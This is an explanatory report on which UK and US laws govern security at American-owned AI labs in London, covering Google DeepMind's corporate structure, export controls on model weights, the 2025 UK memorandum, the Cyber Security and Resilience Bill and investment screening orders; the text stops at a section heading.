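# UK and US Security Authority over American-Owned AI Labs in London

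## The London labs, their American owners and the grounds on which states claim authority

Google DeepMind is an artificial intelligence laboratory with its main base in London. Its owner is Alphabet, Google's American parent company. The lab develops Gemini, the family of general-purpose AI models behind many Google products, and it built AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Four other American developers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, have AI teams in London.

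The labs' work attracts competitors, criminals and foreign intelligence services, so the people, buildings, code and computers involved need guarding, which British officials call protective security. The companies do this themselves day to day. Whether the British or American government can require them to do it in a particular way depends on who owns what inside each company and on how far each state's law extends beyond its borders.

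### Google DeepMind and its companies

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014, and in 2023 merged it with Google Brain, its own AI research group in California, to form Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind is a working unit whose people, property and contracts belong to several companies. Filings at Companies House, the UK's register of companies, show the British part of this arrangement.

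The original company still exists. According to Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*, it was incorporated on 23 September 2010 and has its registered office in London. Another British company, DeepMind Holdings Limited, holds its only share, which has a face value of a hundredth of a penny. Google LLC, the American company that runs Google's business, is further up the ownership chain, and Alphabet Inc. is at the top.

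DeepMind Technologies Limited does not employ the lab's researchers. Its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 states that the workforce is "directly employed by other Alphabet group companies" but does not name them. The most likely employer in London is Google UK Limited. Google UK's *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act* describes a business that provides marketing and research services to the rest of the group, and the company's *Binary Gender Pay Gap Report 2025/26* gives a workforce of about 7,700. Neither document mentions DeepMind, so this is an inference. The lab has over 1,000 staff in London, according to *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks*, a May 2026 notice from the Communication Workers Union, which is seeking recognition there.

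In 2024 DeepMind reported turnover of £1,325 million, all of it research fees from other Alphabet companies, set to leave it a margin. Its largest cost was £1,012 million for staff and related expenses, which other group companies charged to it. Google LLC has promised in writing to support the company financially for at least a year. The balance sheet lists furniture and fittings worth £176,000, and computers written down to nothing, so the machines that train Gemini belong to someone else.

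The company's board is also small. It had two directors in 2024, and Hassabis, then the lab's chief executive, was not one of them. The directors delegate daily decisions to management, which reports on compliance to Alphabet's board, and the British directors receive the same information. A British official who served a legal demand on the company would therefore reach two people with legal duties, but the company employs no researchers and has no data centre.

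Ownership of the lab's inventions is less clear. IPqwery's *DeepMind Technologies Limited*, a patent database listing, names both the British company and GDM Holding LLC, an American company, as owners of many international applications from 2025. Others, including one from October 2025, still name only the British company. Trea, another patent database, lists GDM Holding LLC as the sole owner of a US application published in June 2025. Google LLC, also an American company, holds the US registration for the DeepMind name, according to Gleanmark's *DEEPMIND Trademark*.

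Patents reveal little about who owns the trained models, the asset that matters most for security, because patents are public and developers keep their models secret. The British company's accounts list only one intangible asset, £1.2 million of goodwill. This is weak evidence that the models belong elsewhere in the group, because the company treats research spending as a running cost and would show no asset for a model even if it owned one. The fee arrangement is stronger evidence. Other parts of Alphabet pay the company to do research, and a company that pays for research usually owns the results. The contracts that would confirm who owns the models are private.

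Control over the work has also moved to California. On 5 August 2026 Sundar Pichai, who heads both Google and Alphabet, and Hassabis told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Koray Kavukcuoglu would run Google DeepMind, including the development of Gemini, and report to Pichai. Hassabis would become chair and advise from London. *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu had moved earlier in the year to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, as had Sebastian Borgeaud, who leads an important coding project.

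Accounts differ on how much this changes. In *Behind the exit of DeepMind's CEO* (Nolan, 2026), three anonymous DeepMind engineers described a gradual transfer of power from London to Mountain View. A Google spokesperson rejected that description, saying that much of the leadership would stay in London and the lab would keep its research autonomy. But nobody disputes that the person in charge of Gemini now works in California and answers to the chief executive of an American company.

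### The other American labs in London

OpenAI announced its London office in 2023. Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, reports from the British subsidiary's accounts that it employed an average of 110 people during 2025. By April 2026 the company had roughly 200 staff in London and had leased a building in King's Cross with room for 544. The subsidiary does commercial work and also research, which it charges to its parent. It reported research and development costs of £117.8 million for 2025, up from £48.2 million in 2024. So OpenAI's British research, like DeepMind's, is a service that a local company sells to its American owner, although OpenAI's subsidiary, unlike DeepMind's local company, has its own employees.

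Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, plans offices in the same district with room for 800 people, according to Shehadi's April 2026 article *UK seeks AI sovereignty while US tech companies expand in London*. Its current London staff is smaller.

Microsoft set up an AI hub in London in 2024 to work on language models and the computing systems that support them. The hub is part of Microsoft AI, the division led by DeepMind co-founder Suleyman. Meta has had AI researchers in London since the late 2010s, originally in its fundamental research group, FAIR. Both companies also employ many people in Britain in sales, engineering and other work, and neither gives a separate headcount for AI research in London.

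### Model weights, and where a lab is

Each of these offices has some staff who work with model weights. A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and an architecture, which is the plan for combining them with a user's input to produce an output. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the outputs improve, which can take months on thousands of specialised chips. The trained weights are saved as a file that, for a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive.

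Whoever holds a copy of the weights and knows the architecture can run the model on their own computers. They can also train it further, which is a known way to remove the safeguards that the developer put in. The developer has no means of calling the copy back. An ordinary customer never gets this far: a person who types a question into Gemini sends text to a server and receives text in return, and the weights stay where they are. Researchers who retrain a model or study its inner workings often need more than that, and so a lab must decide which employees may load or copy the file. (For some models the question does not arise. Google publishes the weights of its smaller Gemma models for anyone to download.)

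The question "where is the lab?" has no single answer, because a lab's staff and servers can be in different places. A large part of Google DeepMind's staff works in King's Cross, but Google runs data centres in many countries, including one in Iowa and another at Waltham Cross, just north of London. A researcher in King's Cross can work on any of them without noticing a difference.

Contracts place the lab in a third location. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), a cooperation agreement signed in December 2025, uses "Google DeepMind" to mean Google LLC of 1600 Amphitheatre Parkway, Mountain View. Hassabis, who works in London, signed for Google LLC, and DeepMind Technologies Limited is not a party.

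The people who approve access to the weights may matter more for security than the building, because someone in California can grant or withdraw a permission and, within minutes, change what a London researcher can do. Google's internal access rules, discussed later, determine who those people are.

### Territory, nationality and the item

Jurisdiction is a state's authority to make law for people and events and to enforce it, and international lawyers treat these two powers separately. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice left states wide freedom to apply their laws to events abroad, but held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. So Congress can make an act in London a crime under American law, but FBI agents cannot arrest the suspect there on their own authority. They need British help, or they must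 wait for the suspect to leave Britain.

Territory is the least controversial ground for making law. Britain may regulate what anyone does in London, regardless of their nationality or who owns their employer. The United States may likewise regulate what happens to a server in Iowa, even when the person operating it is in London, so a single login can fall within the territorial authority of both states.

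States also claim authority over their own nationals abroad. An American citizen working in London is still a "US person" under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the main US rules on exports of civilian technology that also has military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the EAR. Some EAR provisions restrict US persons' activities anywhere in the world, including support for foreign nuclear or chemical weapons programmes.

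Companies have a nationality too, normally that of the place where they are incorporated. The International Court of Justice decided the leading case, *Barcelona Traction*, in 1970. Belgium had sued Spain on behalf of Belgians who owned most of the shares in a company incorporated in Canada. The court rejected the claim because the company was Canadian and the right to sue over an injury to it belonged to Canada. The judgment concerned which state may bring a claim on a company's behalf, a narrower question than which state may regulate it, but governments have since relied on it in arguments about regulation too.

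Under this rule, DeepMind Technologies Limited and Google UK Limited are British companies, although Alphabet ultimately owns all their shares. A subsidiary is a separate legal person from its parent, whereas a branch is part of the same company, so a London branch of a Californian company would be American.

US law sometimes applies to foreign companies because Americans own them. The embargo on Cuba binds companies that Americans own or control, wherever they were formed, and since 2012 US sanctions on Iran have covered foreign subsidiaries in much the same way. Most US sanctions programmes, however, do not bind separately incorporated foreign subsidiaries merely because their owner is American, and the EAR's general definition of a US person also excludes them.

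The US government often does not need the exception, because it can give orders to the parent company. Google LLC pays for DeepMind's research, and the companies above DeepMind Technologies Limited can replace its directors. If a US authority lawfully orders Google in California to block certain employees' access to a system, Google can block their access in London, and nobody has to argue that American law binds a British company. Britain can fine a subsidiary or restrict its business, and the parent will lose money, but the subsidiary cannot instruct its owner.

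The remaining ground for authority is a state's connection to the item itself. The EAR apply to every item in the United States and to US-origin items anywhere in the world. They also cover foreign-made items that contain more than a set share of controlled American content, usually 25 per cent by value, and, under the foreign direct product rules, certain foreign goods and technology made with American technology or equipment. Anyone who handles such an item has to follow the rules, including a British company with no American shareholder. Other governments have objected for decades that goods and technology have no nationality in international law, but companies that depend on American suppliers usually comply because BIS can cut them off.

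Where a London lab trains its models therefore matters. Weights in a data centre in Iowa are subject to the EAR because they are in the United States, even if everyone who designed the model lives in London. If the same people trained the weights at Waltham Cross, the EAR would apply only through some other connection, such as American code in the model or a rule covering the output of American-designed chips.

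### A French researcher in London opens weights in Iowa

The EAR use four terms for the movement of technology, two of which apply when nothing crosses a border. An *export* is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. A *reexport* is a shipment or transmission of an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another. A *deemed export* is the release of technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, which the rules treat as an export to that person's country. A *deemed reexport* is the same kind of release in a foreign country to a national of another foreign country.

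Suppose a French citizen works for an American-owned lab in London, and the model weights she needs are stored in Iowa and count as controlled technology.

| What happens | Term under the EAR | Destination in law |
|---|---|---|
| She copies the weights from Iowa to a computer in London | Export | United Kingdom |
| She opens and inspects them in London | Deemed reexport | France |
| A British colleague opens the London copy | No further step | None |
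| She flies to California and opens them there | Deemed export | France |
| She sends the London copy to an office in Zurich | Reexport | Switzerland |

Small facts can change these answers. The EAR go by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so if the researcher had since become British, the second row would no longer apply. BIS explained in a 2016 rulemaking that a release requires actual access that reveals the technology, so a theoretical possibility of access, such as being able to open a file, does not count. End-to-end encrypted data can generally move between countries without counting as an export if the encryption meets the EAR's technical standards and nobody deliberately stores the data in Russia or a country under a US arms embargo. Technology that its owner has published, like the Gemma weights, is outside the EAR.

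Whether an export needs a licence depends on whether the item is on the control list, where it is going, who will receive it and for what use. Most commercial technology can go from the United States to Britain or France without one. The EAR also do not treat a release of controlled technology as a deemed reexport if the employer is authorised to have the technology, the release takes place in one of a group of countries closely allied with the United States, and the recipient is a permanent employee whose only nationalities are from that group. Britain and France are both in the group, so the French researcher would probably not need separate permission.

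A Chinese colleague would not qualify for that exemption, even though he worked for the same British employer in the same building. If the technology required a licence for China, the lab would have to find another exemption, obtain a licence or deny him access to the file. The June 2026 US order also restricted access by nationality, barring foreign nationals from two Anthropic models.

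## Britain's 2025 memorandum with Google DeepMind and the limits of security advice

In December 2025 the British government signed a memorandum with Google DeepMind on public services, science and AI security. The memorandum does not cover how the lab should protect its models, staff or buildings. The government relies there on advice from two agencies and on general laws that mostly do not apply to a research office. A bill in its last stages in Parliament would add binding duties for data centres and some suppliers.

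### What the two sides promised

The parties to the memorandum are the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, acting for the Crown, and Google LLC, the American company. The UK government's published text has three sections of promises followed by general terms.

The first section is about public services. Google DeepMind may lend engineers to government departments, and with Google's cloud business it will explore a version of Gemini for civil servants. It will also try to build a version around England's national curriculum. The second section gives British scientists priority access to research tools such as AlphaGenome, which predicts the effects of changes in DNA. The two sides will also work on setting up automated laboratories in Britain.

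The memorandum's third section covers security and consists mostly of promises by Google DeepMind to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models by agreement with their developers. The company will give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models", exchange technical information about the models' capabilities and the new security risks they bring, and take part in joint research.

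The memorandum does not define "priority technical access", set a timetable or list the models covered, so the two sides have to settle the details each time. AISI might get a finished model weeks before the public does, a version without the usual safeguards, or only early use of a product already on sale. Access does not have to include the weights, since testers can query a model over a network as customers do.

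In the third section, the lab also promises to work with the government on cyber resilience, using AI to find and fix threats at scale. This concerns the country's defences, not the lab's. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament, the minister for AI reported that two government pilot programmes had since used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the code of 18 departments (Narayan, 2026). He did not name the developers of the models.

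Google made a promise about its own security separately, in May 2024, when it and 15 other developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul that Britain co-hosted. The signatories promised to invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insiders to protect unreleased model weights. Those commitments are voluntary too, and each company decides how much to spend and on what.

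### Whether it binds, and how it ends

English courts presume that the parties to a commercial agreement intend it to be legally binding unless they have written otherwise. In the leading case, *Rose and Frank v Crompton*, from the 1920s, paper companies had described their distribution agreement as an honourable pledge and not a legal one. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the agreement was not a contract, but that individual orders the supplier had accepted under it were binding.

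The memorandum is "voluntary, not legally binding", and it does not affect other binding agreements, including future ones. If Google gave AISI a model late, or not at all, the government would have no legal claim under the memorandum. A separate contract for a particular test, such as one with confidentiality terms, would still be binding.

The memorandum runs for 36 months from the last signature, until December 2028. It has no clause on leaving early, changing the terms or settling disputes. Neither side needs an exit clause, because neither has obligations and either can stop. The consequences of stopping would be political. Google sells services to British departments and has reason to want ministers' goodwill, although under the general terms taking part will neither help nor harm its bids for public contracts.

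The government has reorganised its departments since the signing, and Narayan's statement came from the Cabinet Office. The reorganisation should not affect the memorandum, because the Secretary of State signed it on behalf of the Crown, which continues regardless of which department does the work.

Britain has similar memoranda with two other American developers. It signed one with Anthropic in February 2025, mainly on public services and scientific research, and one with OpenAI that July, with more emphasis on building data centres and expanding the company's London office. Both provide for work with AISI but are not legally binding. The government's access to all three companies' models therefore depends on continued agreement.

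### What NPSA and NCSC can do for a private lab

Two agencies advise private companies on protective security. The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) is part of MI5, the domestic intelligence service, and deals mainly with people, buildings and espionage. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and deals with computers and networks.

NPSA advisers could review a King's Cross lab's doors and visitor rules, suggest checks on new employees, and brief researchers on how foreign intelligence officers approach people, often by posing as recruiters online. NCSC could pass on technical signs of an attack, such as an internet address that a hacking group uses, and help after a breach. Its free Early Warning service alerts organisations to suspicious activity on their networks. The two agencies jointly publish Secure Innovation guidance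 for technology companies. In 2023, NCSC and its American counterpart published guidelines on building AI systems securely, which cover protecting model weights.

The agencies sometimes issue general warnings. NCSC's *Cyber chief*, a notice from November 2026, warned that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. It blamed years of "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed and called for urgent investment, which the NCSC cannot require.

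The agencies' governing statutes limit what they can require of labs. The Intelligence Services Act 1994 authorises GCHQ to advise and assist on protecting information, and NCSC works under that provision. The Security Service Act 1989 makes MI5 responsible for protecting national security but gives it no authority to direct private companies. MI5 can investigate a suspected spy inside a lab and obtain warrants to intercept the suspect's calls. It cannot use that power to set security standards for the employer, and a lab can legally ignore NPSA's advice on physical security.

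Security advice can gain force when a body with legal powers adopts it. NCSC wrote the Cyber Assessment Framework, a list of security outcomes for organisations to achieve, and regulators use it to judge whether energy, water and transport companies are meeting their legal duties. Government departments can also write security conditions into contracts. A company that keeps information classified as Secret on its own premises needs a facility security clearance, which involves inspections. But these conditions are meant to protect the government's information, and they would cover a lab's model weights only if the contract involved them.

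### Duties that already bind a lab

Data protection law comes closest to a general security duty. Any organisation that handles personal data in Britain must protect it with appropriate measures and must normally report a breach that puts people at risk to the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator, within 72 hours. For a lab, this covers staff records and any users' conversations that researchers study. It covers a model's weights only if they contain personal data, as they may when the model has memorised parts of its training text, so the law might not apply even if a lab lost the weights of its best model.

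Company law also requires directors to act with reasonable care, and a director who ignored a specific warning from MI5 might well breach that duty. But the directors of DeepMind Technologies Limited owe it to the company, which Alphabet controls, and the government cannot sue on the company's behalf.

Britain's main cyber security law is the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 (NIS Regulations). They cover operators of essential services in energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure, along with online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing services. These organisations must manage risks to the computer systems behind their services and report serious incidents.

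The list includes Google's search engine and cloud business, but not AI research. Gemini generates the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results, and cloud customers can rent it. Arguably, then, the weights of a released Gemini model are part of the systems on which a regulated service relies, so Google must already protect them. Nobody appears to have tested this argument. It would not cover models still in development, which may be more valuable targets.

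### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill, which would amend and extend the 2018 regulations, was not yet law at the start of December 2026. The government introduced it in November 2025. The Commons passed it on 16 June 2026, according to the list of stages on UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, and a Lords committee examined it in September. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and that the Lords were due to return to the Bill on 7 December. Much of the Bill will need further regulations after it passes.

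The Bill would bring three main groups under regulation: data centres, managed service providers (companies that run other organisations' IT systems) and "designated critical suppliers". According to *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, a briefing by the law firm Travers Smith, the rules apply to anyone who provides the relevant services in the UK, wherever the provider is established.

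The Bill's test for data centres is size, measured by rated IT load, which is the electrical power the computing equipment can draw. The threshold is 1 megawatt for a data centre that serves other organisations and 10 megawatts for one that serves only its owner. A rack of the newest AI chips draws about 120 kilowatts, so 10 megawatts is enough for roughly 80 racks.

A data centre's size is a reasonable guide to how many people would notice if it failed, but a poor guide to the value of what someone could steal from it, since the weights of a large model fit on a portable drive. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes a proposal from Baroness Kidron that would let Ofcom, the communications regulator, bring smaller data centres under regulation. Ofcom could do so only if it considered an incident there likely to have a significant impact on the economy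 or daily life in the UK. A theft that left every service running might not meet that test either.

Organisations covered by the Bill would have to send a first notification within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident and a fuller report within 72 hours, with copies to the NCSC. Business Quarter notes that the duty would include significant incidents that affect the security of systems without interrupting any service. A theft of model weights from a regulated data centre could therefore be reportable even if no customer noticed.

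The strongest power is the national security direction in clause 43. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025), the bill as introduced would let the Secretary of State order a "regulated person" to act when a threat to its network and information systems put national security at risk. The order would have to be necessary and proportionate. Ministers have given closer monitoring and the isolation of high-risk systems as examples of what an order might require. Anyone who disobeyed could face a penalty of up to £17 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

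Only a regulated person can receive such a direction. Regulated persons are operators of essential services (including data centres above the threshold), digital or managed service providers that the regulations cover, and designated critical suppliers. A company outside these categories cannot receive one, even if it is important to national security.

Some directions would be partly or wholly secret. In committee on 10 February 2026, Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked whether Parliament would have some way to scrutinise even redacted directions, and the minister said yes. Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026) records that Spencer returned to that answer two weeks later on a point of order, after the committee had received a letter. The public might not find out if ministers directed a company that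 held an AI lab's models.

### A London office and a British data centre

The table covers a hypothetical American-owned lab that has a London research office with a small server room but no data centre. It shows who would have duties under the Bill in its original form, depending on where the lab keeps a model's weights. It excludes any duties the owner has for a search engine or cloud business.

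| Where the weights are | Who must secure the systems | Who can receive a direction |
|---|---|---|
| Server room in the London office | Nobody | Nobody |
| Space that the lab rents in a British data centre of 1 MW or more | The data centre's operator | The data centre's operator |
| The lab's own British data centre, 10 MW or more | The company that runs it | The company that runs it |
| Iowa, with researchers logging in from London | Nobody | Nobody |

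The office falls outside the Bill because it does none of the listed activities. Its server room is far too small to count as a data centre, and its research for its parent company is not a managed service because the researchers do not run the parent's IT systems. If an intruder stole a researcher's password and copied an unreleased model, the lab would probably call NCSC for help, but the Bill would not require it to. Nor could a minister use clause 43 to make the office put stronger locks on its doors.

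If the same weights were moved to a large British data centre run by the lab's owner, as Google runs the one at Waltham Cross, the owner would have to manage the risks to its systems, report incidents and let Ofcom inspect. The Secretary of State could also give the owner directions. An order to isolate certain machines at Waltham Cross would cut off researchers in King's Cross who were using them, so Britain could use its power over the data centre to control work in an office that the Bill does not regulate.

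The protection is weaker in rented space. The operator is responsible for the building, electricity, cooling and physical access, while the lab manages its own servers and decides who has passwords to them. An operator could meet all its duties and a thief with a valid password could still copy the weights remotely. The same weakness could remain at a site that the owner runs if the regulator treated staff permissions as part of the research business rather than the data centre.

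The owner could also avoid the duties by moving the model file to another country. Copying it can take less than a day, and the Bill's data centre provisions do not forbid it. The next section covers whether British investment screening or export control laws would.

### Routes by which the Bill could reach a lab

A regulator could designate a lab as a critical supplier. In a policy paper, the UK government presents this power as a way to bring the most important suppliers to essential and digital services under mandatory cyber requirements. Under the original Bill, the regulator must find that an incident affecting the supplier's systems could disrupt a service it supplies, and that the disruption would likely have a significant effect on the economy or society. An AI developer whose model helped balance the electricity grid might qualify, but a London office that sells nothing outside its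 own group would struggle to, regardless of what its researchers knew.

In October 2026 the government proposed to go further. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion article critical of the move, Smith (2026) describes a new government clause with powers to inspect AI companies, test their systems and require developers to test their models. Smith argues that a developer anywhere in the world could fall within the Bill as a critical supplier if an energy company used its model.

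That reading makes the clause sound broader than the aims the minister described. On 12 October Narayan told Parliament that the government was considering how to strengthen the Bill so that operators understood and guarded against AI cyber attacks and loss of control over AI systems. He mentioned reporting near misses and sharing lessons from incidents. Both accounts start from essential services and the AI they use. If the clause survives into the final Act, it could give Britain real authority over a developer in California, but through the developer's customers, not because its researchers work in London.

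Ministers could also extend the list later, because the Bill lets the Secretary of State bring new kinds of organisation within its scope by regulations. Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Sixth sitting)* records MPs' debate on this power, in which Lincoln Jopp, a Conservative MP, pressed the government on why it had included some sectors and not others. AI research could be added if ministers could show that it met the statutory test, which concerns activities essential to the economy or to daily life.

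### Partnership or duties in law

The government's case for voluntary partnership is mainly about access. AISI needs to see the most capable models before the public does, but they belong to foreign companies, which can choose whether and when to offer them in Britain. Narayan could cite results, since AISI, with more than 100 technical specialists, was then evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He also said the government could not rely solely on the companies to assess their own risks, but the remedy he put first was independent testing, which requires the companies' agreement.

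Some evidence suggests that regulation can delay access. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the European Union. The EU has a general AI law and Britain does not, but the gap is only four percentage points and their other laws also differ. The figures also concern products for the public, and a duty to secure model weights in a London office would not obviously give a developer a reason to hold back a release.

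Critics of the voluntary approach focus on its fragility. Narayan himself said that Britain had spent weeks working with the labs and the US government to "retain" AISI's access, which was in doubt after American requests in 2026 (described in a later section). *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November, lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of statutory powers for model access, of mandatory incident reporting and of a power to stop dangerous systems. Members of the House of Lords have also called for emergency powers to shut such systems down, as Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

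Dependence on foreign suppliers has been a separate complaint. In June 2026 MPs voted 255 to 77 against an amendment that would have required a "digital sovereignty strategy" setting out how the government would deal with reliance on foreign technology, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

None of the committee's ten gaps is specifically about protecting a lab from spies and thieves. The closest one concerns controls on training, containment and the use of models inside the company. The debate in Britain has focused much more on the harm AI systems might do to the public than on theft from the labs that build them. Parliament could give the committee everything it asks for and still leave security at the King's Cross lab to Google.

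There is a good argument for a duty on that point. A developer that loses its weights bears the commercial loss, but if a hostile state uses the model to attack British hospitals, other people bear the harm, so the developer may spend too little on prevention. The main difficulty is practical, because Google decides centrally who may load or copy its models, and most of the systems are abroad. A British regulator could fine the local employer for a weak door or a careless visitor policy, but changing who can copy the weights would require a duty that bound Google LLC itself.

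## British powers to stop an AI lab's technology leaving the country

Two British laws can stop technology from leaving the country. The National Security and Investment Act lets ministers block or impose conditions on deals that give someone control of a company or an asset. Export licensing law lets officials refuse permission to send certain goods, software and information abroad, even between offices of the same company.

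Britain's investment screening and export control laws would not normally stop Alphabet from moving DeepMind's technology from London to California. Alphabet has controlled DeepMind since 2014, so it has little left to acquire, and model weights do not appear to be on Britain's export control list. Whether an exception applies depends on which Alphabet company owns the technology, where it is going and how the recipient will use it.

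### What counts as gaining control

Under the *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, ministers can intervene only if a person gains control of an entity, such as a company, or of an asset (a "trigger event"). The Act gives its powers to the Secretary of State, and in practice a Cabinet Office minister uses them.

A person can gain control of a company by raising their share of its stock or votes above 25 per cent, above 50 per cent, or to 75 per cent or more. They can also gain control by acquiring enough votes to pass or block any class of company resolution, or by becoming able "materially to influence" the company's policy, which an investor with a small stake might do through a seat on the board. Foreign companies count if they carry on activities in Britain or supply goods or services to people there. The sale of an American AI developer with a London office could therefore be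 a trigger event, even if the buyer and seller were both American.

Assets include land, physical objects and "ideas, information or techniques" that have economic value. The Act gives trade secrets, databases, source code, algorithms and software as examples. It does not mention model weights, but they almost certainly qualify because they are valuable information. Such information must be linked to the UK. Use in connection with activities in the UK is a sufficient link, so weights stored in Iowa can qualify if researchers in King's Cross work with them.

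A person gains control of an asset by acquiring a right or interest in it, such as a licence, that lets them use it, use it more than before, or direct how it is used. A thief who copies a lab's weights can use them but acquires no right to them, so the theft is probably not a trigger event.

### Notice, review and orders

A buyer must notify the government before crossing one of the share or voting thresholds in a company that works in one of 17 sensitive areas. The *National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities)* (2021) regulations define these areas, and only activities in the UK count.

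Artificial intelligence is one of the 17 areas. The definition covers companies that research AI, or develop products that use it, for any of three purposes: identifying or tracking people and objects, advanced robotics, and cyber security. Google DeepMind works on both robotics and cyber security, so a buyer of its British company would very likely have to give notice. A deal that needed approval and went ahead without it would be void.

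The UK government plans to narrow this definition. In its consultation response, *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026), it promises to exclude most companies that only use AI and to concentrate on those that create or modify AI systems. A lab that builds models would remain covered. The changes were still proposals in August 2026, according to *United Kingdom government publishes the fifth annual report* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Baker McKenzie.

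Nobody has to give notice before buying an asset or gaining material influence over a company, although the parties can do so voluntarily to find out whether ministers will intervene. Ministers can still review these deals, because they may "call in" any trigger event, notified or not, if they reasonably suspect that it has created or may create a risk to national security. They must call in a completed deal within six months of becoming aware of it and within five years of its completion. The five-year limit does not apply to a deal that is void for lack of approval.

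A review lasts up to 30 working days. Ministers can add another 45 if they reasonably believe there is a risk and need more time, and the acquirer can agree to further extensions. Time the government spends waiting for information it has formally demanded does not count toward these limits.

During the review, ministers can make an interim order to stop the parties from doing anything that would prejudice the outcome, such as handing over the asset. To make a final order, they must be satisfied, on the balance of probabilities, that there is a trigger event and that it creates a risk. The terms must be necessary and proportionate. A final order can block a deal, reverse it or allow it on conditions, and can appoint someone to supervise the parties.

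These orders can govern what people and companies do abroad, but only if they are UK nationals or residents, are formed under UK law, or carry on business in the UK. Google LLC almost certainly carries on business in the UK, because it provides Google's services to British users. An order could therefore lawfully control what the American company does with a file in California, though British officials could not go there to enforce it.

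Disobeying an order is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Ministers can instead impose a penalty of up to £10 million or 5 per cent of a business's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a further daily penalty of up to £200,000 or 0.1 per cent. The maximum penalty depends heavily on which company disobeys. Five per cent of 2024 turnover was about £66 million for DeepMind Technologies Limited and more than $17 billion for Alphabet, whose revenue was about $350 billion.

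### What ministers have ordered so far

The first deal the government blocked under the Act was a licence to use information. *Publication of notice of final order* (2022), from BEIS, then the business department, names the parties as the University of Manchester and Beijing Infinite Vision Technology Company. The university had agreed to let the company use its SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7 vision-sensing technology to develop, make and sell products. SCAMP chips process an image inside the sensor, which makes them fast and reduces the power they use.

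Linklaters' *First deal blocked under UK's NSIA* reports that the government blocked the deal because the technology had both civilian and military uses, and the buyer could use it to build defence or technological capabilities that might threaten national security. The law firm Stevens & Bolton's *First blocking of asset deal under NSI Act* (2022) points out that the deal did not require notice because it concerned an asset, but one of the parties had notified the government anyway. Ministers changed the order in January 2023 and kept both parties subject to it, according to BEIS's *Publication of notice of final order variation* (2023).

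The Manchester case is the nearest precedent for a deal over model weights, because the university was not being sold and would have kept its own copy of the technology. If a London lab agreed to license an unreleased model to a Chinese company, ministers could call in the agreement on the same basis.

American buyers have generally received conditions rather than refusals. In February 2025 the government let ESCO Technologies, an American engineering group, buy a British defence supplier called Ultra PMES through a subsidiary. The conditions in the UK government's *Acquisition of Ultra PMES Limited by ESCO Maritime Solutions Limited* (2025) go well beyond anything that Britain's security agencies can require of an AI lab. They include:

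- security clearances for members of the board
- a non-executive director and a chief security officer appointed by the government
- a board subcommittee for issues of UK national security
- a government-approved plan for complying with the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the American rules on arms exports
- work on contracts for British defence programmes to be done only in the UK, by the ESCO subsidiary

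In certain circumstances, ministers can also make the owner sell the capabilities that British defence depends on. The order binds the American parent as well as the two British companies. One of its stated aims is to keep classified or sensitive information from unauthorised people, including foreigners.

Two other orders required American buyers to keep technology in Britain. IonQ, an American quantum computing company, bought the British firm Oxford Ionics in 2025. The UK government's *Acquisition of Oxford Ionics Limited by IonQ Inc* (2025) requires IonQ to keep current and future generations of the firm's quantum hardware in the UK, where the government can have them assessed. IonQ must also keep the science and engineering work, qualified staff, manufacturing capacity, and "tangible and intangible assets" there. The risk the government identified was simply Oxford Ionics's leading role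 in the field.

The other order, dated February 2024 in the UK government's *Acquisition of CPI Intermediate Holdings Inc by Iceman Acquisition Corporation*, involved an American group that already had American owners. When the aerospace company TransDigm bought the group, ministers made TransDigm keep the research, development and manufacture of atomic clocks at a British subsidiary, CPI TMD, in the UK. A change of ownership in the United States thus let British ministers set terms for a business in Britain, and the same could happen if another company bought OpenAI or Anthropic.

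### The 2014 purchase and moves inside Alphabet

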